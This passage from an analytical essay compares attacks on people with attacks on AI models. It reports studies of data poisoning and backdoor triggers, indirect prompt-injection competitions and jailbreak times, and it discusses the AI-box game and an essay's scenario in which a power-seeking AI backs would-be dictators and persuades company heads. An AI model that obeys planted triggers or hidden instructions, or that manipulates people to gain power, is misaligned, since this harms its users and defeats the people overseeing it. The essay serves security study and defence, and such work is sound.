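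In the first task, each choice between two squares led to a smiling or a sad face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 smiles to each square, so it couldn't simply make one better. It put smiles on the square it wanted the person to choose when they were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's smiles when they were unlikely to choose that one. Participants reasonably favored the adversary's square, because it gave smiles more often in the rounds they saw and they couldn't see the smiles they had missed on the other.

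In the third task, the adversary repaid generously at first and then kept more and more, returning nothing in the last round. It had learned this strategy from the records of 232 people, without instructions about trust. Fraudsters use much the same method when they let a target withdraw an early profit.

These are real weaknesses, but the tasks were tiny. The second adversary caused about two extra errors in 350 rounds. Each adversary also controlled what participants saw, within fixed rules, and was built using records of hundreds of people performing exactly the same task. Nobody has such records for a decision like whether to betray a particular employer. The tricks were also quite specific to the learner they were developed against. An adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained against a simple learning algorithm succeeded only 58% of the time against the imitation of humans, compared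 with 76% for the adversary trained on that imitation.

*Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, studied the choice between squares and the key-pressing task, and classed 36% of people as resistant. People's behaviour before the manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be (a correlation of −0.60), far better than the persuasion questionnaire predicted who would follow a bad adviser. But the prediction came from watching people do the same kind of task, and the resisters had hardly any preference to begin with. Resistance of this kind may have no connection with resisting a fraudster.

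*Learning to Lie* (2025) tested an attack on something closer to an ordinary decision. An AI assistant advised 25 teams honestly for ten rounds and then tried to mislead them for fifteen. Teams facing an attacker trained on data did significantly worse than their first ten rounds predicted. An attacker based on a psychological theory of trust had a weaker effect that could be due to chance (P = 0.12). The evidence is thin because each attacker faced only 12 or 13 teams, but it suggests that a manipulator may gain more from data than from a psychological theory.

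### Pictures that change what people see

The closest human parallel to a flaw in a computer program may be in vision. Small changes to the pixels of a photograph can make an image-recognition network mistake an elephant for a clock, while people still see an elephant. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that such changes also bias people who see an image briefly, though the bias was significant only when they answered quickly.

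In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) achieved much larger effects by designing the changes with networks trained to withstand such attacks. They showed 119 people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. With the strongest changes they focused on, about 90% of answers didn't match the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes designed with ordinary networks had almost no effect on people.

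The method required no information about the viewers. Training a network took about eight days on four graphics processors, and designing 100 altered pictures then took five minutes. So if an attack on people exploits something that human brains have in common, it can take a lot of work to prepare but almost none for each target.

But the strongest changes, measured pixel by pixel, were almost a quarter as large as the typical difference between two photographs, so some viewers may simply have reported a faint dog that was now in the picture. Viewers also had only nine answers to choose from. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* criticises earlier studies of this kind because people's agreement with a network depends on which answers the researchers offer. In one example, a network had classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and the test was whether people would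 still choose "volcano" when the alternatives included a lighter and a table lamp.

Subtler changes do much less. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. When no pixel differed from the original by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255, 389 people picked the version the researchers expected 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that wasn't used to design the changes picked it 85.3% of the time. The manipulation therefore changed about one human choice in fifty, on a question with no good answer.

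Veerabadran and colleagues worry that such changes might one day make a politician's face look more trustworthy. They cite research on priming, the idea that unnoticed cues influence later behaviour, but several of the best-known priming results have failed to replicate. For now, the image experiments show that people share some flaws in perception, but not that a picture can make anybody act.

### Two hours with a pretend AI

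None of these adversaries could hold a conversation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used a role-play called the AI-box experiment to support the claim that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". One person plays an AI locked inside a computer and the other plays the gatekeeper. They exchange text messages for two hours, and the AI wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let it out.

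*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the game's rules. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into a release doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse every time. The players agree to keep the conversation secret.

*AI in a Box Experiment* reports that the first gatekeeper would have earned $10 by refusing for two hours, and that the second had a $20 bet. In *shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky recalls asking a sceptic whether a superhuman AI could persuade him. The man thought about it seriously and said he couldn't imagine anything it could say that would. Yudkowsky beat both gatekeepers. People then offered him up to $5,000 if he could beat them too, and he played three more games. *AI-Box Experiment*, a later history, reports that he won the first of these and lost the other two.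 He stopped in 2005 because he disliked what losing did to him.

Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The two losses came last, when the stakes were larger. This is weak evidence that larger stakes made the gatekeepers firmer, because three wins and two losses in random order would end with both losses one time in ten.

Later players have added anecdotes. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage says that winning as the AI is much easier than most people assume. But Tuxedage won only one of the two games as the AI and won the other as the gatekeeper. There is no complete list of games, and a gatekeeper who simply refuses for two hours has less reason to publish an account. The players are also volunteers with an unusual interest in AI, and people who find the idea silly are unlikely to take part.

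The secrecy makes even the wins hard to interpret. A gatekeeper may have let the AI out because he decided that it deserved its freedom in the story, because he was tired, or because he thought a published defeat would warn people about AI. A guard in charge of a real AI would not have that last reason.

Still, the games show that someone who is sure of refusing can give in. Defenders add that the AI player was only human, had two hours and had to get the gatekeeper to release it explicitly, while a real AI could try for years. But the gatekeepers had little to lose. Prisoners have years to work on their guards and a much stronger motive than a $20 bet, yet very few talk their way out, partly because prisons, unlike the game, don't let one guard decide alone.

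### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the most intelligent being in the universe couldn't find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right. If he thinks there is almost no chance that he should, and would need to be nearly certain before acting, the bound puts the risk close to zero for a message of any length. But his example pairs an extreme request with a very short message, so it tells us little about a smaller request made after a month of daily conversation, or about a person already in despair.

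It also relies on his prediction of his own behaviour. Yudkowsky's sceptic made a similar prediction and was wrong. Few of the people who went to 450 volts under orders in Milgram's experiments would have chosen that voltage themselves, so what a person wants to do when left alone is a poor guide to what someone else can get them to do.

People who argue about superhuman persuasion often have different abilities in mind. It helps to separate them into levels:

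| Level | What the persuader could do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good salesman | Win people over about as well as a skilled human does | Models beat professional canvassers and debaters in short text chats |
| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a cause | 4% of the Unification Church's workshop guests were full-time members two years later |
| A leader for each person | Do the same to millions, with a separate approach for each | Short profiles added 0.4 points out of 100 to the models' effect |
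| Hypnotist | Make people act out of character by means they don't understand | Students pretending to be hypnotised did the same dangerous tasks as hypnotised ones |
| Puppeteer | Produce any action the body can perform | None |

One argument against the highest levels is that a persuader has too little information about the person. Two computers can show the same screen while running different operating systems, and an attack that works on one will fail on the other. Two people may likewise give the same answers in a chat for quite different reasons. The work by Dezfouli and colleagues supports this argument, since hundreds of records were enough only to bias a choice between two squares. But the argument is strongest for a stranger who has one evening to persuade someone. An AI assistant that has handled a person's messages for a year has far more information, and no experiment has tested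 what it could do with it.

With enough data, a persuader might build a simulation of the target and test thousands of arguments on it. The adversary did roughly this with its imitation of people, and its success rate fell from 76% on the imitation to 70% on real participants. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that predictions get worse when an adversary pushes people into situations that the data don't cover. A persuader who wanted a target to do something extraordinary would need accurate predictions in such a situation.

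Another argument is that human behaviour is chaotic, like the weather, so small unknown differences soon ruin any forecast. This seems a strong objection to the puppeteer, who needs a particular movement at a particular moment, but a much weaker one to a fraudster, who doesn't care whether the target pays on Tuesday or Friday. The fraudster can also adjust his approach after every reply. Unpredictability may even help him, since a target who refuses on most days might agree on a bad one.

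Some sceptics go further and say that the brain is not a program with flaws that a hacker could find. They point out that technology companies have vast amounts of data and strong reasons to perfect targeted advertising, yet their ads still fail most of the time. This is good evidence against an easy trick that works on nearly everyone, because advertisers would use one if they had it. But it tells us little about attacks that involve befriending one person over several weeks, which would take too much work to be useful for selling ordinary products. The altered pictures also show that the brain has at least one kind of flaw that researchers can find with a computer. However, an attack on a flaw in a program can work every time, whereas the best phishing lure at the Californian hospital system fooled about 31% of its recipients.

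The abilities at the top of the table may not matter much. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that an AI seeking power would need only a modest edge over the best human persuaders. Lenin and Hitler took over countries without superhuman abilities, so an AI could back people like them. Because most would-be dictators fail, it could support many at once and drop those who made no progress.

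One reader of the essay doubts that AI will gain even a modest edge soon, since evolution has been improving human persuasion for a long time. The experiments with debaters partly support this objection. The models persuaded people more than even coached debaters did, but only when the models could write longer and faster replies. The best human persuaders may be close to the limit of what anyone can do with a given number of words, but a machine can use more words.

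The plan to back many candidates doesn't require the AI to manipulate any chosen person. If each of 300 candidates had a 1% chance of taking power, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because the candidates would compete with each other and the discovery of the first few plots would put everyone on guard. The essay treats people who develop delusions while talking to chatbots as proof that existing AI can "hack" humans, although nobody knows how many of them would have become ill anyway.

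The essay's other suggestion does depend on particular people. It is that the heads of AI companies would be easy to win over because they already expect AI to turn out well. In the bound's terms, they would start with a high μ for the claim that their own model is trustworthy. That is plausible, but a company has only one chief executive, so the AI couldn't move on to 299 others if he refused. He may also need other people's agreement. If a dangerous decision required three people who made up their minds separately, and the AI had a 30% chance of persuading each, it would persuade all three only 2.7% of the time. If the other two usually trust the chief executive's judgement, its chance could be close to 30%.

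## How one successful attack on an AI model reaches many copies

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once. The copies respond to a given text in much the same way, so an attacker who finds a text that works on one can use it on the rest. A new session also usually starts with no record of earlier ones, so even a thousand failed attempts don't change how the model responds to the next. A chief executive who resists manipulation, by contrast, remembers the attempt and may tell colleagues about it.

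Attempts are also cheap. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier for tailored messages, 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes government researchers who sent a model thousands of automated prompts until it complied with a dangerous request it had refused.

### What 250 planted documents did

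Data poisoning reaches every copy because the attacker acts before the copies exist. In the October 2025 study that set off the exchange on Hacker News, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents at random through the training data that taught the model to write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

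The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing among at each step. Perplexity is low for sensible text and very high for random text. They counted an attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase large enough to make the text noticeably worse.

None of the 24 models acquired a reliable backdoor with 100 documents, but models of all four sizes did with 250 or 500. The 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by about 400 or more in the others.

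Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, so 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and only 0.00016% of the largest's. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset the dilution.

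The study tested only three document counts, so the number needed could have risen from 110 to 240 as models grew without changing any of these outcomes. But Anthropic, which took part in the study, also published graphs of when the backdoor appeared during training, and they suggest that the number needed fell, if anything, as models grew. The two largest models started to write gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, and the smallest after 150 to 250.

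Gibberish is fairly harmless and easy to teach, but Souly and colleagues also got an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data (1,000 to 100,000 examples). However, they planted these examples in the much smaller data set that a developer uses to turn a raw model into an assistant, and few outsiders can reach that data. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives a realistic version of this second stage. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

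The largest model in the study was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers put the documents into the data themselves. According to Anthropic, getting documents into the data is the main obstacle for real attackers, more than the number of documents.

lazide's guess that a few poisoned documents might get 90% of models to misbehave therefore needs correcting. Among models that had read at least 250 of the documents, the success rate was close to 100%, but this says nothing about what share of the world's models would ever read them. Companies train on different data and filter it differently.

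### Getting into the data and surviving the training

Two studies from 2026 deal with these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of the text that outsiders add to web pages ends up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages and simulated the planting, to avoid harming anyone. Only 3.4% of the pages had a place for outsiders' text. On those pages, 71.9% of the planted text survived when software extracted the text of the page, and 5.5% of what was left passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives

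0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

An attacker who tried to post on 250 random pages would, on average, get a third of one document into the data. To get 250 documents in, they would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which wouldn't accept the text. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and think automated posting could reach that many. So the attack looks feasible, but it takes much more work than writing 250 documents.

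The second study tested a backdoor meant to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, run a harmful command. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% came from planted documents. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. The table gives the share of test requests on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

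| Parameters | More effective trigger | Less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates look high because each request was tried 32 times and counted as a success if any try worked. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only 8% per try would produce the 92.7%. Still, the backdoor had survived every stage of ordinary training, and the agents almost never produced the command without the trigger.

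This took about 500,000 planted documents, 2,000 times as many as in the October study. With 2,500 documents, the less effective trigger worked at least once on 1.4% of requests. In a version with 20 times as many documents, the rate was only 0.8%, so both figures are mostly noise from single training runs. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to make an agent do something harmful.

The two follow-ups also found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that the second stage of training removed more of the bias in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion. One possible reason is that a bias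 affects ordinary conversations, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor needs a trigger that clean training data never contain. But the studies also differed in how much text they planted and how they measured success, and all of these models are small.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Poisoning is slow because an attacker may have to wait months for a company to train its next model. Attacks on a finished model produce results within seconds. In one kind, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read while working for a user. The agent may then follow those instructions instead of the user's.

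*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Of the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, at less than $5 of prize money each. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, which real attackers seldom can, so a criminal sending a single message would probably succeed less often.

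Successes on every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. If all 37 scenarios had been equally vulnerable and attempted equally often, that rate would have produced at least one success in roughly 80% of them, but participants succeeded in only 13 (35%). A model can therefore be vulnerable to some requests and very resistant to others, much as clicks on phishing emails were concentrated among some employees.

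To measure how often attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to reach many models therefore does better to develop attacks against the most robust one. One family of nearly identical texts worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

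Some attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had already worked on. Models usually generate text partly at random, so copies with identical weights can give different answers. This makes little difference to an attacker who can try again, but an attack that works on one copy may not work on every copy the first time.

Some participants used tactics that people also use on each other. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and promising rewards or threatening punishment came third, with a success rate of 4.0%. They take this as evidence that well-known social tactics still work on models. The evidence is rather weak, because the average for all attempts was 3.2% and skilled participants may have favoured threats. A better test would be to send the same request with and without the threat. The models date from 2025, and the more robust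 ones released since then may respond differently.

Newer models resist hidden instructions better. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that attack success rates had fallen over time. In the reruns, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks from later rounds of the same competition. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% is a much better result than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%, because the Gemini figure was the success rate of a single attempt.

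OpenAI's own automated attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra. But OpenAI had trained Astra against similar attacks, so these were probably easier for it to resist than new ones devised by a stranger. In another test, the models came across a message board full of improper instructions during a browsing task. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra never did, though it still interacted with the board in 27% of cases.

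Part of this progress may come from training on old attacks. The competition's organisers gave developers the attacks that had worked on their models, and any fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers train against it. A new competition with new attackers would be a fairer test.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

A jailbreak gets a model to help the attacker with something its developer trained it to refuse. The most reusable kind, a universal jailbreak, works for a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions roughly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

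Jailbreaking a leading model now takes longer. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a known jailbreak for requests about biological weapons and other biological misuse on one model, but needed over seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak for another model released six months later. Such differences depend mainly on how much a company spends on defences and what it wants to defend. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team, which attacks models to test them, said that the latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. Jailbreaking was often much easier for requests outside the best-defended categories.

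The Decoder reports that in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful hacking request in the test. The earlier record of seven hours was for biology, so the two figures don't show that progress has stopped. Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 the institute announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems.

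Astra refused in 91.5% of OpenAI's jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's resistance, because OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests partly from prompts meant to defeat earlier models. But the system card's jailbreak tests measure the model alone, without the filters used with it in public.

A model's capability is only weakly related to how hard it is to fool. In data from an earlier public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Dziemian and colleagues found a similarly weak relation, which could be due to chance.

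### One repair for every copy

Because the copies are identical, a company that runs all of them on its own computers can also fix them together. It can change the weights or add a filter, and the attack may stop working everywhere on the same day. The institute reports the jailbreaks it finds to developers so that they can fix them. OpenAI also retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so that an old weakness doesn't come back unnoticed.

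However, a repair can fail or cover only the reported attack. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

Developers can also make up for the model's lack of memory. A model that starts afresh in every session has no record of the 500 suspicious requests the same person made yesterday, but the company can check the account. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra take account of earlier conversations and treat risky accounts more strictly. Attackers then have to consider the accounts they lose as well as the money they spend on tokens. Filters outside the model add another obstacle, because a separate program that checks the answer may block an attack that got past the model's training. Filters work best for subjects with few innocent uses, since one that blocked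 every question about computer security would also block the people who repair computers.

Backdoors are harder to repair because the developer may not know they exist. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% on general tests before it became an agent, and a clean one scored 58.3%, so the scores gave no reason to suspect a backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a harmful command whatever caused it. Anthropic is more optimistic about defence and points out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

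Developers don't have this central control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Users can switch off its filters and cheaply undo its refusal training. The developer can publish a safer version but can't change the copies people already have, so a jailbreak that works on those copies today will keep working.

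## People and models compared on cost, reuse and repair

A downloaded model resembles a person in one respect, since nobody can repair it from a distance. In most other respects, attackers face different conditions with people and with models:

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cost | Little for a script or a copied website | Hours of expert work for a jailbreak, or about 190,000 attempted web posts to plant 250 documents |
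| Per-target cost | Cents for an email, dollars for ten minutes of attention, weeks of work for a friendship | About a cent per attempt |
| Success rate | 6% to 13% of phishing emails got a click at two large employers | 0.5% to 8.5% of hidden instructions worked, depending on the model |
| Variation between targets | Large and hard to predict | Small between copies, large between models |
| Memory of earlier attempts | Usually, and people warn each other | None in a new session, unless the company keeps track |
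| Attempts allowed | Few before a target stops replying | Thousands, until the company closes the account |
| Transfer | The best lure at a hospital system caught 31% of recipients | Attacks that beat the most robust model worked 44% to 81% of the time on others |
| Repair | One person at a time, and training helps little | Every copy the company runs at once, but no downloaded copies |

By these figures, models are not easier targets than people on any single attempt. The two success rates are hard to compare, because clicking a link is a much smaller lapse than secretly carrying out a stranger's orders, and the models in that competition date from 2025. But someone attacking a model can accept a low success rate, because trying again is so cheap.

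### How reuse changes the cost

We can use the formula for cost per success, F/(np) + c/p, to work out how much reuse is worth. In an example with invented figures, one attacker manipulates people by hand, spends $50 on each and succeeds with 10% of them. Another spends $100,000 developing an attack on a model, which then costs one cent per use and works 90% of the time. Software might cut the cost of manipulating people to 50 cents each without lowering the success rate.

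| Attack | Number of uses | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| People, by hand | Any | $500 |
| Model, never repaired | 1,000,000 | 12 cents |
| Model, repaired early | 1,000 | $111 |
| People, automated | Any | $5 |

The attack on the model becomes cheaper than manual manipulation of people after 222 uses, and cheaper than automated manipulation after about 22,300. If the developer repairs the model after a thousand uses, automated manipulation is 22 times cheaper. Reuse doesn't help an attacker who has a single chosen target. The attack on the model then costs $100,000, while manual manipulation costs an expected $500 if the 10% rate applies to that person.

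Automation also has a shared cost, which the table leaves out. Heiding and colleagues put $16,120 worth of work into building their phishing software. With that included, automated manipulation would cost about $166 per success for a thousand people and $5.16 for a million. Software moves much of the cost of manipulating people from c to F, which makes the economics of fraud more like those of attacking a model.

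The costs for people and models may not become the same, because someone still has to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on social media ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. The ads cost $3.63 per conversation, and the model's text cost about 5 cents. The researchers assumed that each conversation would raise support for a policy by 5 percentage points in the long run, as in their survey experiments, which gives $74 per persuaded voter. If the model's text were free, this cost would fall by only a dollar. Paying people to talk lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them from a survey panel lowered it to $48.

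The number of people willing to listen was also limited. Of 8,253 people who saw the version of the ad that offered payment, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing this version to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes.

Their figure of $100 per persuaded voter for ordinary video ads assumes that only 1% of an ad's effect in a survey would remain in real life. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. They applied no such discount to the chatbot. At 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot would be by far the more expensive method.

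### When every target is alike

An attacker can reuse an attack only if the targets share a weakness. Security researchers were arguing about this long before language models. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the dominance of Microsoft's products put the whole internet's security at risk. The standard analogy is the Irish potato famine. Irish farmers had planted a single variety, and one disease destroyed it everywhere, whereas South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of varieties.

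Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw in any given program. If a thousand offices use the same program, there is a 10% chance that attackers can break into all of them, and otherwise they can't break into any. If the offices are spread evenly over ten programs with unrelated flaws, the chance that attackers can break into all of them falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that they can break into at least some rises to 65%. Any particular office has a 10% risk in both cases.

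Diversity in software protects a population from total loss, but it doesn't protect any given member, because an attacker who wants one particular office can study the program that office uses. Similarly, differences between people keep a single script from fooling everyone, but an employee who happens to be waiting for news about vacation can still fall for a message about it.

Critics of the 2003 report doubted that diversity would help much. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes the analyst Gartenberg, who pointed out that 16 of the previous year's 29 official security advisories involved Linux or other open-source products. He believed that attackers go after whatever is popular, so a successful alternative would become the next target.

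Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later accepted part of the criticism in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that the Storm worm, a particularly virulent program that spread between computers, had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same software still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. He added that running several systems takes more money and expertise, and that two varieties are little better than one.

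Copies of one language model can run behind different filters and with different permissions, so an attack that works on one company's assistant may fail on another's. Only a handful of companies make the leading models, so a customer who switches gains little diversity, especially if the models make the same mistakes.

There is some evidence that different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 exam questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies.

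Such agreement may only mean that some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of data, allowing for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models got wrong because of a shared weakness would also look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, but the similarity reappeared once they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell from the data which of the two explanations is right.

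A similar problem affects a figure from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. But Spiro measured error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome was the same for all three models. Forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

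Even so, copies of the same model are clearly much more alike than people are. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, so ten copies are worth only 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 3.6. That is more diverse, but it is still a long way from ten separate minds.

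Shared mistakes on exams and forecasts are only indirect evidence about whether attacks transfer between models. Testing transfer directly is better. In the competition with hidden instructions, attacks transferred far better from robust models to weak ones than the reverse. Models may also become less alike. In a simulation from *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), people choose models that suit their politics, and their feedback can then push the models in different directions.

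### Television and Pavlov's dogs

Mass media can reach millions of people at once, at a tiny cost per person. At the $50 per thousand views that American campaign workers reported for 2024, showing a video ad to one more person costs five cents. Whether attacks on people scale also depends on how many of those viewers change what they do.

Campaign contact and advertising seem to have hardly any effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets of experiments. Persuasion worked when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. It also worked when a candidate had taken unusually unpopular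 positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding voters it could persuade.

As with fraud, selecting the right people worked better than talking to everyone. According to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters responded to its canvassers. In one state, using the results to decide whom to visit gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition.

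Finding that one more leaflet has no effect on average doesn't show that the media as a whole have no influence. Voters in these experiments had already heard from both sides for months, and no control group went without television or the internet. To measure that influence, researchers have to change what people see over a longer period.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions, for instance on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

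This asymmetry may explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which switched the algorithm off, found so little effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that those experiments couldn't show whether the algorithm had already changed people's views. The X study of 4,965 people is good evidence that a feed can move average opinion. Such a shift can decide a close election, but it is very different from getting 90% of people to do the same thing, and it gives the feed's owner no control over any particular user.

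Conditioning comes closer to working on everyone. In a common laboratory experiment, a tone sounds just before a puff of air hits the eye, and after enough repetitions most people blink at the tone alone. But people already blinked at the puff, and the procedure only attaches that response to a new signal. Training someone to blink at a tone won't make them reveal a password, though a conditioned fear might well influence a decision. A backdoor in an AI model, by contrast, can attach a signal to an output the attacker has chosen.

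Conditioning also needs a session with each person, and the response fades if the tone keeps sounding without the puff. lazide had allowed for this in the original exchange, saying that getting the same behaviour from 90% of people would take massive training of the whole population "with ongoing specific reinforcement". In the formula, conditioning has a high success rate (p) but also a high cost per target (c), while a television ad has a low c but a very low p. A reusable attack on a model can combine a high p with a low c until someone repairs the model.

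Old frauds are a better argument that people share weaknesses. In the nineteenth century, swindlers sent letters about a rich prisoner who would reward anyone who helped to free him, and the emails about a prince's frozen millions follow much the same plan. The script costs almost nothing to copy, and no company can withdraw it. People who have heard of the fraud may be safe from it, but each of them has to hear about it separately, and there are always new adults who haven't. In the invented example, a repair after a thousand uses made the attack on the model about 900 times as expensive per success. A fraudster doesn't face that risk, because no single repair can protect the whole population. These frauds could have lasted this long without working on most people, though, since a fraud that costs very little can stay profitable with one victim in ten thousand.

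### One persuader with a billion listeners

An attacker can also influence people through a model they all use. Nearly all the money in the chatbot campaign by Chen and colleagues went on getting people to talk. An attacker using a popular assistant would avoid this cost, because its users start the conversation themselves.

Suppose someone spends $100,000 to bias an assistant's answers on one subject. If a million people ask about it and 1% of them change their minds, each changed mind costs $10. If a hundred million people ask and the same share change their minds, each costs 10 cents. These figures are invented too, but they show how an attack can be very cheap per person persuaded even when its success rate is very low. The assistant's owner could bias its answers without attacking it.

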